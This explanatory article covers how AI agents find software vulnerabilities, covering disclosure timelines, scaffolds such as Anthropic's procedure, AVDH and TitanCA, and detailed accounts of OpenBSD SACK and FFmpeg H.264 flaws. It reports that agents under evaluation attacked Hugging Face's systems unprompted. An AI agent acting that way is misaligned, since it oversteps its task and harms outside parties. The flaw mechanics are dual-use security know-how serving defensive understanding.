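# Why AI agents are good at finding software vulnerabilities, and why their persistence is a cyber risk

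## Software flaws, exploits and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as opening a file or starting a program, reads the result and chooses its next action. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it source code, the instructions that programmers write. Since 2024, agents have found security flaws that the makers of widely used software did not know about. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published evidence and concluded that by October 2025 agents could find flaws, prove them real and repair them without human help.

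### What counts as a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. Suppose a small server has a function for testing the connection. The user sends a word and its length, such as "hello" and 5, and the server sends the word back. To build the reply, the server starts where the word is stored in memory and copies as many characters as the user's number specifies. The programmer forgot to make the server compare that number with the word's real length before copying, so a user who sends "hello" with the number 500 gets back "hello" and the next 495 characters in memory, which might include part of someone else's password. Adding that comparison would fix the flaw.

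An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a real effect. Here one short message is enough, but many exploits take far more work. Suppose the server copied the user's data into a fixed space of 64 characters, again without checking the length. A message that was too long would overwrite the neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes choose the extra data so that the program runs the attacker's own code.

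Both variants are memory-safety flaws, in which the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for the data it is handling. They are typical of C and C++, older languages that leave such checks to the programmer. In a logic flaw, every memory access is valid but the program's rules are wrong. An online shop might check that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice on the screen belongs to that customer, so anyone could read other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that automated techniques have trouble with flaws that involve complex business rules or many steps between components. A machine can detect an invalid memory access while the program runs, but an invoice shown to the wrong customer is harder to detect because the program doesn't crash and the invoice looks normal.

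### From discovery to an installed fix

When a software flaw is handled well, someone finds it, proves it is real and reports it to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the code. The maintainer then writes and releases a fix, or patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

Suppose a researcher notices the missing comparison in the server on 1 March. The flaw is only suspected at this point, because an earlier part of the program might reject oversized numbers. On 3 March the researcher sends a test copy of the server a message that makes it return memory it should not reveal. That message is a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows a reported flaw is real. The researcher reports the flaw to the maintainer on 4 March. The maintainer triages the report, which means judging whether it is genuine and how urgent it is, and releases a fix on 10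 May. A hospital that runs the server installs the fix on 10 September.

Until 4 March the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. An attacker who had found it first could have used it against every copy of the server, even fully updated ones. An earlier study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks went on for 312 days on average before the flaw became public. Between 4 March and 10 May the maker knows about the flaw but has not released a fix, and many practitioners still call it a zero-day during this period.

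From 10 May the flaw is an N-day, a public vulnerability with a fix that many users have not yet installed. The hospital stays open to attack through it for four months. Such a delay is not unusual. By another estimate in the survey, a patch for client software in large organisations can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. An attacker who checks the new version of the server against the old one sees an added comparison and can work out what was missing. For this reason Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. Language models have sped up this analysis. In *Policy and Disclosure*, a statement of Project Zero's current rules, Silvanovich (2026) argues that defenders can reasonably, if imperfectly, assume no delay between a patch's release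 and the flaw's exploitation. On that assumption, systems are at risk for the whole "patch gap", the time between a fix's release and its installation.

### Coordinated disclosure and CVE records

The researcher in the example told only the maintainer. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately and keeps the details secret for a set period, usually 90 days, so that the maintainer can release a fix first. The researcher reported the flaw on 4 March, so the 90 days ran until 2 June, and the fix on 10 May came in time.

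Project Zero set disclosure deadlines out of frustration. For more than a decade, the researchers who later formed it had let vendors decide when to publish details of flaws, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero had counted under its deadlines by July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% before the details were published.

Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw gave attackers little help, because its reports usually covered only one part of an attack and anyone with the skill to build the rest could find other flaws anyway. The case for keeping a flaw secret while the maintainer works on a fix depends on nobody else being likely to find it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%, a small risk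 in exchange for giving the maintainer time to work. Project Zero set a deadline partly because it already doubted that attackers were so far behind researchers in finding flaws.

AI has weakened both premises. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would publish details 90 days after each report whether or not a fix existed, and Silvanovich set out a schedule for shortening the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the period at Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, from 90 days to 30 for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company says it is seeing more rediscoveries, though it gives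 no rate in the announcement.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how soon to publish full technical details after a fix. Anthropic will still wait 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait, arguing that attackers can recover the details from the patch almost at once and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy.

Shorter deadlines protect users only if maintainers become faster. With a 30-day limit, the details of the server's flaw would come out on 3 April, 37 days before the fix. Vendors raised this danger with Project Zero. They also warned that a harsh deadline might push less severe bugs ahead of worse ones or lead some companies to stop trying. The change therefore comes in steps. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that maintainers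 will eventually "burn out and give up". When attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic's limit is seven days.

Once a flaw is public, people need a common name for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program authorises organisations, many of them software vendors, to give each vulnerability a unique identifier and publish a CVE record that describes it. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* recommend doing this as part of the first public disclosure. The hospital's administrators can then check the identifier against the software they run. The number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026. They are the nearest thing to a public census of software flaws, but they don't include zero-days that attackers keep secret.

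### Fuzzers, static analyzers and human auditors

Long before AI agents existed, programmers looked for flaws with automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzzer testing the invented server would soon send a word with the wrong length. If that length were large enough, the server would try to copy memory it isn't allowed to access, and the operating system would stop it. A smaller length might produce only an odd reply, which a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss. Fuzzers also test only the code their inputs reach, and many programs discard malformed input within the first few lines of code.

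A static analyzer examines code for suspect patterns without running it. It could flag the server's copy because the length comes from outside the program. It might also flag dozens of other copies where an earlier function had checked the length, and someone would have to review them all.

Human auditors read the code and look for assumptions its author made that an outsider could violate. They can find the invoice flaw because they understand what an invoice is for. But they are slow and scarce, and large programs have millions of lines.

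All of these methods have a mathematical limit. Under Rice's theorem, which CSET connects with the search for vulnerabilities, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never reading outside its own memory. Any automatic checker must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or fail to reach a verdict on some programs. The theorem also applies to AI. But AI can still find many more flaws, or find them more cheaply, because the theorem rules out a guarantee for all programs and has little bearing on how many flaws a good search can find in one of them.

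Fuzzers and static analyzers produce candidate flaws in bulk, and many are false. According to Lbath and colleagues, this is why human experts still had to do the triage, proof and repair. To triage a warning about the server, an expert has to establish whether an outsider can reach the suspect line and what an attacker would gain there. The expert then has to prove the flaw is real by constructing an input that passes every earlier check and still reaches that line with the wrong length.

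Repairing a flaw requires understanding what the code is supposed to do. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", which means blocking one route to a flaw while leaving its cause in place. A maintainer who made the server refuse the number 500 would block the researcher's message but not one containing 499. Experienced people make subtler versions of this mistake. One study cited in the survey examined 4,080 security fixes and found that about 7% had not fully removed the vulnerability.

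### Agents, runs and persistence

Much of this human work consists of trying something, reading the result and deciding what to try next, and an agent works the same way. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, instructions and memory and controls when a run ends. Some developers call the scaffold a "harness", and Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably in its engineering guidance.

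Suppose the model is instructed to look for memory-safety flaws in the server's code. No programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. The model first requests a list of the files, and the scaffold retrieves the list and adds it to the model's input. The model then requests the file that handles incoming messages, identifies the copy operation with the unchecked length, and writes a short test that sends "hello" with a stated length of 500. The scaffold runs the test and returns all 500 characters of the result, and the model writes its report. If the server had rejected the message, the scaffold would have added the rejection to the input too, and the model might have looked for the check that caused it or tried a different number.

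People differ in how much of the work they leave to the system. Lbath and colleagues use "agent" only for systems that plan and run a whole task themselves, even if a person has to prepare the target or step in when the system gets stuck. On their scale, more autonomous agents finish the task on a given target without intervention, and the most autonomous also choose their own targets.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the final report. Models process text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A token budget limits how many tokens an agent may use in a run, and therefore how much the run can cost. The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or when the scaffold stops it, for instance because the budget has run out.

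An agent's claim that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A vulnerability report can also be fluent and wrong, so the test message that brings back 500 characters is better evidence than the paragraph describing it.

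An agent's persistence is its tendency to keep trying until its task is done. If forty test messages fail, it sends a forty-first or starts reading the next function in the code. Security specialists also use the word for an attacker's access to a computer that survives a restart, such as through a hidden program that starts up with the machine. An agent can be persistent in the first sense without leaving anything behind on a computer.

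This habit is useful in a search for flaws, but it can also lead agents to act outside their task. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing them to. The two questions here are why agents find flaws so well, even in code that experts and fuzzers had searched for years, and why their tendency to finish what they start is a risk even when nobody intends harm.

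## How an agent searches a program for flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, describes the short procedure the researchers used to search for flaws with the model. In almost every case, nobody intervened between the opening request and the agent's report.

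### Anthropic's procedure

The researchers first put a working copy of the program and its source code in a container, a closed-off environment with no connection to the internet or other systems. There the agent can crash, alter and restart the program as often as it needs to. But the agent can't see how the program is protected elsewhere, which makes it hard to judge how severe a flaw is. A hospital, for example, might run the program behind a firewall that blocks the message needed to exploit the flaw. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tried 24 pairings of a model with an agent program on the code of a working product. They report that the models' severity ratings were usually too high, partly because the models could not see every protection around the code.

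The request is one paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." It names no type of flaw and no method, so the agent has to decide what to look for and how. A negative answer to such an open request is weak evidence, because the agent may report that no bug exists after a single attempt fails to find one.

Large programs have too many files to give each the same attention, so the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines a few constants gets a 1. One that takes in raw data from the internet, or checks who a user is, might get a 5. The researchers start with the highest-rated files and work down. But the model rates the files before any agent has studied the code in depth, and the money may run out before an agent searches a low-rated file that contains a flaw.

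Each file then gets its own agent, and many agents run at once. Without this division, they might report the same obvious flaw hundreds of times. This works less well for flaws that span several files. For example, a program might read a length in one file and change it in another, causing harm in a third. The agent can open the other files, but it first has to identify them as relevant.

As in the example of the invented server, the agent reads the code in its file, forms a hypothesis and runs the program to test it. It may add lines that print intermediate values, or use a debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its memory. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that older automated tools could not adapt each step to the result of the last one. The agent finishes by either stating that it found nothing or writing a report with a proof of vulnerability and steps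 for reproducing it.

A test may fail because the hypothesis is wrong or because the agent built the test badly, and in the second case an agent that moves on too early can miss a real flaw. Runs of the same model on the same code can also find different flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the security flaws that the same model found in two runs combined.

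Finally, a new agent running the same model receives the report and checks whether the flaw is "real and interesting". This removes flaws that are genuine but would affect one user in a million under odd conditions. Such a filter also discards good reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own findings, then examined 1,232 reports that the models had rejected and judged 680 of them to be true. Many of these were duplicates of flaws the model had kept elsewhere. Counting each flaw once per run, the models kept 3,979 real flaws and lost 455, about one in ten. At Anthropic, human specialists check the most severe surviving reports before the maintainers receive them.

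### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers depend on it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data completely and in order. TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can confirm which ones arrived.

Suppose an OpenBSD machine sends bytes 1 to 20 and the network loses bytes 11 to 14. Under TCP's original rules, the receiver can confirm only that it has everything up to byte 10. The sender then repeats everything from byte 11, including the six bytes that had already arrived. Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver also confirm that it has bytes 15 to 20, so the sender repeats only the four missing bytes. An internet standard proposed SACK in 1996, and OpenBSD added it in 1998.

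OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, which are stretches of data that it has sent but the receiver has not confirmed. Here the list contains one hole, from byte 11 to byte 14. When a new SACK message arrives, the kernel, the core of the operating system, goes through the list and shrinks or deletes every hole that the newly confirmed range overlaps. The message may also reveal a new hole. If the machine then sends bytes 21 to 40 and the receiver confirms only 31 to 40, bytes 21 to 30 are missing. The kernel detects this hole because the confirmed range starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, and it attaches the new hole to the last one on the list.

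Before doing any of this, the kernel checked that the end of the range was within the data it had sent, but it did not check the start. This was usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

A second weakness was in the step that attaches a new hole, which worked only if the list still had a last hole to attach it to. If a single message deleted the only hole and also called for a new one, the kernel would write to an invalid address and the machine would crash. In the example, the range would have to start at or before 11 for the kernel to delete the hole, and after 20 for it to add another, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

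TCP's numbers, however, run in a circle. They are 32 bits long, so after 4,294,967,295 they start again at 0. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and checks the sign of the result. This measures the shorter way round the circle, so it gives the right answer as long as the numbers are less than half a circle apart (about 2.1 billion), as they always are in genuine traffic.

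The method's failure is easier to see on a smaller circle, where the numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again. Suppose the hole is still at 11 to 14 and 20 is still the highest confirmed byte. An attacker at the receiving end claims to have a range that starts at 68 and ends at 17, and the end passes the check. Going forward from 68 to 11 takes 43 steps, less than half the circle, so 68 counts as coming before 11 and the kernel deletes the hole. Going forward from 20 to 68 takes 48 steps, also less than half, so 68 counts as coming after 20. The kernel then tries to attach a new hole to the list, which is now empty, and crashes. On the real circle, the attacker needs a start about 2.1 billion away from the genuine numbers, which the kernel accepts because it doesn't check the start of the range.

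An auditor who examined each part of this code separately could reasonably pass it. The unchecked start matters only if the comparison can go wrong. The comparison goes wrong only for numbers that are very far apart, and a check on the start would have rejected those. The step that attaches a hole fails only when the list is empty, which never happens if the comparisons are correct. The programmer recorded this assumption in a comment that describes the last hole as "not NULL", meaning that it exists.

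According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found the unchecked start and then the weakness in the attaching step. An agent that works in a loop can keep a harmless-looking fact and use it in a later hypothesis. Once it has noticed the attaching step, it can look for a number that satisfies both conditions, and the unchecked start lets it try numbers that real traffic would never contain. The layout of the code also helped, because the patch that OpenBSD (2026) released on 25 March corrects two places about a hundred lines apart in the same function, and an agent assigned to that file had both in front of it. Either correction alone would prevent this crash. One rejects any range that starts before the oldest unconfirmed byte, and the other makes the kernel confirm that a last hole exists before attaching another.

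The flaw let an attacker crash machines remotely and repeatedly, which could bring down a company's network, but it did not let the attacker read their data or take them over. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the developers fixed it with a three-line patch, labelled it a reliability fix and published it two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice. Anthropic considered it the most critical flaw found in about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The case is good evidence that an agent can combine subtle facts in old, heavily reviewed code, but weaker evidence of how much danger OpenBSD's users had been in.

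### Pipelines that divide the work in advance

Anthropic's procedure leaves nearly every decision during the search to the agent, while Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, fixes the order of the work beforehand. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH), a chain of specialised agents in which each stage must finish before the next begins. The hypothetical online shop whose customers can read each other's invoices shows what each stage contributes.

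AVDH starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the program and which parts they can reach. One agent works out what kind of software it is and which folders to skip, such as those that contain only tests. Others study particular areas, such as how users log in and what they are allowed to do, and another combines the results. For the shop, the threat model would record that customers and administrators have different rights. A consultant must approve the threat model before the search continues, because a mistake in it would misdirect every later stage.

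Next, agents running a small, cheap model read every relevant file and list the entry points, where user input enters the program. The shop's invoice page is one, since the customer supplies the invoice number in the web address. For each entry point, another agent then collects the relevant code, which may be several files away. For the invoice page, that would include the login check, the permission rules and the code that fetches the invoice. This stage addresses the weakness of assigning one agent to each file, but only for entry points that the small model has listed.

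The collected code goes to an access-control agent, a data-flow agent, or both, to form hypotheses about flaws. The access-control agent works out who can reach the page and would suggest that any customer can open any invoice. The data-flow agent follows the invoice number through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command that an attacker could alter. Google Cloud wants these agents to produce many hypotheses with little self-criticism. The consultant adjusts a filter that then removes those with low confidence.

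Several validation agents assess each remaining hypothesis. They run at a high "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, so that they consider more possibilities. Another agent then weighs their verdicts. It confirms the hypothesis, marks it as disproven if the evidence contradicts it, or rejects it if it doesn't fit the threat model or isn't a vulnerability. A consultant then tries to reproduce each confirmed flaw on running software and discards it if the attempt fails.

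In AVDH, a person runs the decisive test, while Anthropic's agent runs it itself. This may be partly because the teams look for different flaws. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws, which tools can confirm automatically. A logic flaw like the shop's is a flaw only because it breaks a rule about what customers may see, and the threat model states that rule.

Mandiant had used AVDH for ten months by August 2026. During an investigation into stolen company code, it found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days. Its work on public software has led to 12 CVE identifiers, and another dozen flaws are still being disclosed. In total there are tens of thousands of findings, but Google Cloud does not say how many the consultants discarded.

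TitanCA, a joint project of Singapore Management University and the Singaporean government's technology agency, is more rigid still. It examines single functions, the named blocks from which programmers build software, whenever someone submits a change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe four modules:

- The Matcher compares the function with a database of known vulnerable ones, and a language model judges whether a resemblance is more than superficial. If it is, TitanCA flags the function at once. Otherwise the function moves on.
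- The Filter is a model trained on pairs of explanations, one sound and one plausible but unconnected to the right answer. It discards functions that it considers safe.
- The Inspector stages a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a moderator summarises the exchange and a review board decides.
- The Adapter retrains the detection models on false alarms from the organisation that uses TitanCA.

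By March 2026, TitanCA had analysed code from over 127,000 public repositories and found 203 zero-days that the developers confirmed and fixed, of which 118 had CVE identifiers. It found these using only the Matcher, Filter and Inspector, because the project does not run the Adapter on public code.

The team settled on this design after two earlier ones failed. They first trained a single model to do the whole job, but it produced too many false alarms to handle. They then ran the Filter and the Inspector side by side, which wasted money because the Inspector calls a model several times for each function. Running the cheap Filter first cut the cost substantially.

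Zhang and colleagues' experience with TitanCA supports having several models challenge each other's readings when a system can only read code. They conclude more broadly that a team of specialised agents will consistently beat a single larger generalist, but the single model they abandoned judged code without running it, and none of TitanCA's modules runs the program either. An agent like Anthropic's can also remove false alarms by trying to exploit the suspected flaw. TitanCA also misses whatever lies outside the function it is analysing. It might have caught the OpenBSD flaw, whose two weak points are in the same function, but it would struggle with the shop if the missing permission check belonged in another function. The project's second phase, which began in March 2026, extends the analysis beyond single functions.

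### What structure adds as models improve

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested whether better models still need this kind of help. They ran four models of different strength in DeepSec, an open-source scaffold, and varied how much guidance the models received. The guidance ranged from a bare request to look for vulnerabilities in a file to detailed instructions and a call graph. The instructions included a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms, and the call graph showed which functions call which others and how outside data can reach them.

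The full package raised the severity-weighted yield of flaws by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The gain was 36% for the mid-range GLM-5.1, 20% for the cheap but capable Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, though 2% is within the normal variation between runs. The unweighted counts separate the effect of the instructions from that of the call graph.

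| Model | Bare request | Detailed instructions | Instructions and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

*Confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs.*

Every model did better with instructions, and only Gemma improved further with the call graph. GLM-5.1 more than doubled its yield with instructions alone, then lost most of that gain when the call graph was added. But its runs with instructions alone cost about $71 each, compared with $24 with the call graph, so the higher yield may have come from doing more work. Yields also varied by as much as a third between runs. Even so, GPT-5.5 gained the least from both the instructions and the full package. Its clearest benefit from the full package was a drop in false reports, from 10% to about 5%.

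*Beyond the Model* (2026) found a similar result in ordinary programming. It compared scaffolds on a standard set of real software problems, and the advantage of elaborate scaffolds over a very simple one generally shrank as models improved, though not smoothly in every model family.

*MetaVul* (2026), however, shows that a strong model can still gain a great deal from its scaffold. Its method automatically rewrites a scaffold many times, using pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. The improved scaffolds raised accuracy by up to 23.3 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6, which Carlini and colleagues counted among the frontier models of April 2026. The task was to tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. This is much narrower than searching a whole program, and careful instructions on what to compare may matter more in the narrower task.

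Tools remain useful because a model, however well it reasons, cannot observe a program's memory without something that displays it. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) studied commercial programs whose source code is unavailable. General-purpose agents came close to specialised ones at finding flaws but struggled to prove them. Once given tools for exploring compiled code and controlling a debugger, they became competitive at proving flaws too.

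Large searches also need a program that stores results, removes duplicates and resumes interrupted work. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, argues that security analysis requires hundreds of separate investigations whose results last from one run to the next, and that a prompt cannot provide this. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for simulated attacks on networks, accepts that work on scaffolds may bring only temporary benefits if models learn to do the planning themselves. It adds that every action an agent takes passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold is the natural place to record actions and block dangerous ones. Agents will still need this recording and blocking when models are more capable.

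The best models thus seem to be getting less out of advice on how to look for flaws, but they still benefit as much from tools, records and limits. Weaker models still benefit from all four, which matters because these models are cheap. *Revelio*, which describes another scaffold, reports finding real flaws with two of Anthropic's smaller models.

### From single steps to unattended searches

An early success came in early October 2024, when Big Sleep, an agent that Google's Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release (Google Project Zero, 2024).

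Big Sleep, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a narrower task than Mythos Preview. It looked for variants of flaws that people had already reported, as Willison (2024) emphasises in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The agent starts from a known flaw, so it doesn't have to decide what kind of mistake to look for. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reports that Google's researchers failed to find the SQLite flaw again with traditional fuzzing. Even so, Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team as calling its results highly experimental and saying that a fuzzer built for the particular program would probably do at least as well. By October 2026 Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them.

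Lbath and colleagues, a team led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a scale modeled on the levels of self-driving cars to date the growth in autonomy. The scale runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, through A1, where it only advises a person, to A5. They count a level as reached only if most of the results hold up when maintainers or other recipients check them.

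| Level | What the system does | First shown on real software |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Performs specific steps that a person sets out | Early 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares the target or helps when it gets stuck | Later in 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without intervention | Discovery: June 2025; patching: October 2025 |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | Discovery: July 2026 |

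At A2, a model might write the small program that connects a fuzzer to the code under test, or draft a fix for a static analyzer's warning, but a person had designed everything around that step. The survey's date for unattended discovery is based on XBOW, a commercial agent that submitted flaws to companies offering rewards. By June 2025 the companies had closed 886 of its reports and, according to XBOW, judged 72% of them genuine. If the survey counts only results with checkable details or independent confirmation, the date moves to August 2025.

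By October 2025, agents were also patching flaws unattended. CodeMender, a Google agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and maintainers of the Linux kernel and of Netty, a networking library, had accepted fixes from other agents. There is less evidence on how well agents patch flaws than on how well they find them, because few developers publish how many of their agents' fixes work.

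AI agents also did most of the scoring for the survey, drawing on more than 50,000 sources. When two authors scored 16 entries, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level for only 10. They then wrote stricter rules and had the agents rescore everything. This time they agreed on the highest level for 15 of 16, and they reviewed each dated step by hand. The dates mark the first documented use, so a capability may have existed earlier.

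The scale measures what systems have done without human help, but teams may still choose to involve people. AVDH would probably count as A3 because a consultant approves the threat model partway through. Mandiant introduced AVDH months after other agents had reached A4.

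## What models trained on code notice that older tools miss

### What a model learns from code

Much of the code that language models are trained on comes with a public record of its flaws, including CVE entries, security advisories, fixes and developers' discussions of what went wrong. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe this material as rich and heavily scraped. Training data drawn from it contains many unchecked lengths like the one in the invented server, often next to the comparison that someone later added.

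Such experience is useful because, as CSET notes, most of the flaws people find each year are variants of known patterns. Critics often complain that language models mostly reproduce what they have read, which CSET argues can be a strength in a search for flaws.

A static analyzer also works from patterns of past mistakes, but only those its makers wrote down as rules. A model uses names, comments and documentation to work out what code is for, and it can compare that purpose with what the code does. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview does this reliably. For example, it recognises that a login function should admit only authorised users, even if a mistake in the code lets others through.

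Finding some flaws also requires knowledge from outside the program. Claude Opus 4.6 found one such flaw in CGIF, a library for making GIF images. Anthropic said that triggering it requires a conceptual understanding of LZW, the compression method that GIF files use (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). A fuzzer can only change bytes and monitor the result, without using any knowledge of how LZW works.

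### The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg for years and written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. Mythos Preview still found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of the slice number for each block position.

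Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. FFmpeg initially sets every entry to 65,535 to mean "no slice owns this position yet". Real video uses a few slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number.

An attacker, however, can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. Suppose a block in the last slice lies at the left edge of the picture. The decoder checks whether the position to its left belongs to the same slice. No block exists there, and the table's entry still contains the marker, which matches the last slice's number. FFmpeg therefore treats the missing block as real, writes outside its memory and crashes.

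Random changes to ordinary videos are very unlikely to produce such a frame. If the slices do not overlap, the frame needs at least 65,536 blocks, or about 16.8 million pixels, which is twice the size of a 4K frame. Fuzzers usually favour small files because the program processes them faster. Many fuzzers also keep an input when it makes the program execute new lines of code, then build further inputs from it. But a frame with 60,000 slices can make the program execute the same lines as a frame with five, so the fuzzer may discard it even though it is much closer to triggering the flaw. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic says that automated testing tools had already executed the line that contains the flaw.

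A static analyzer could warn that FFmpeg copies a 32-bit number into a 16-bit space, but large C programs do this in many places, and it is usually harmless. It is harmful here only because FFmpeg's programmers gave 65,535 a special meaning, a convention that the rules of C do not express. Someone who has seen many such markers knows to ask whether a real value could ever equal this one, and can then check the counter. As in OpenBSD, the flaw comes from several facts that each look harmless on their own.

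The choice of marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues rated the flaw as not critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, which would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The several hundred runs that found this flaw and others in FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The case is strong evidence that a model can find flaws that fuzzers and human reviewers missed for 16 years.

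### Variants of known flaws

When a developer fixes a mistake in one place, the same mistake may remain elsewhere. Google Project Zero built Big Sleep partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Fuzzing was missing these variants, but attackers evidently found them worth searching for by hand.

Older tools for variant search match code patterns or signatures, so they can miss the same mistake when another programmer has written it differently. An agent can start from what the mistake does. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes such a system, which reasons from a known bug to new ones, and reports new bugs in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, where Big Sleep had already found vulnerabilities.

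Anthropic describes a case in which Claude also turned to variant search unprompted, while examining Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude first fuzzed the program and then analysed the code by hand, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's change history and found a fix for a security problem. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one that still lacked the protection, and built a file that crashed Ghostscript.

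### Flaws that cause no crash

To find a logic flaw like the one in the hypothetical shop, a tool needs some idea of what should have happened. The logic flaws that Carlini and colleagues list include some that let people log in without a password or second factor and others that let strangers make themselves administrators. Mythos Preview found code in the Linux kernel that was written to give ordinary programs a memory address, which undermines a defence that depends on keeping such addresses secret.

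Anthropic withheld the details of these flaws because the software's makers had not fixed them, so Galea Curmi and Wilde's results are easier to assess. The product they scanned is written in TypeScript, a language that rules out most memory-safety flaws. Their 24 pairings of model and agent program found 265 distinct security flaws in it. The largest group, 68 flaws, let users get around the product's policies. Another 55 let an outsider make the server send requests to a destination they chose, and 25 were failures to check who a user was or what that user was allowed to do. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss most of these flaws.

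### The AI Cyber Challenge

Companies choose which of their discoveries to announce. The AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, allows a fairer comparison between models and fuzzers. It used real open-source software, while a similar DARPA contest from 2014 to 2016 used simplified programs for an artificial computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge.

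*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the competition's final, held in August 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants reached it. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system had to work for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in C and Java projects. Most were new, though modelled on old flaws, so the language models could not have seen them in training. In some tasks the flaw could be anywhere in the project, and in others it was in a recent change. A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a fix up to six, and a team lost points if many of its submissions were wrong.

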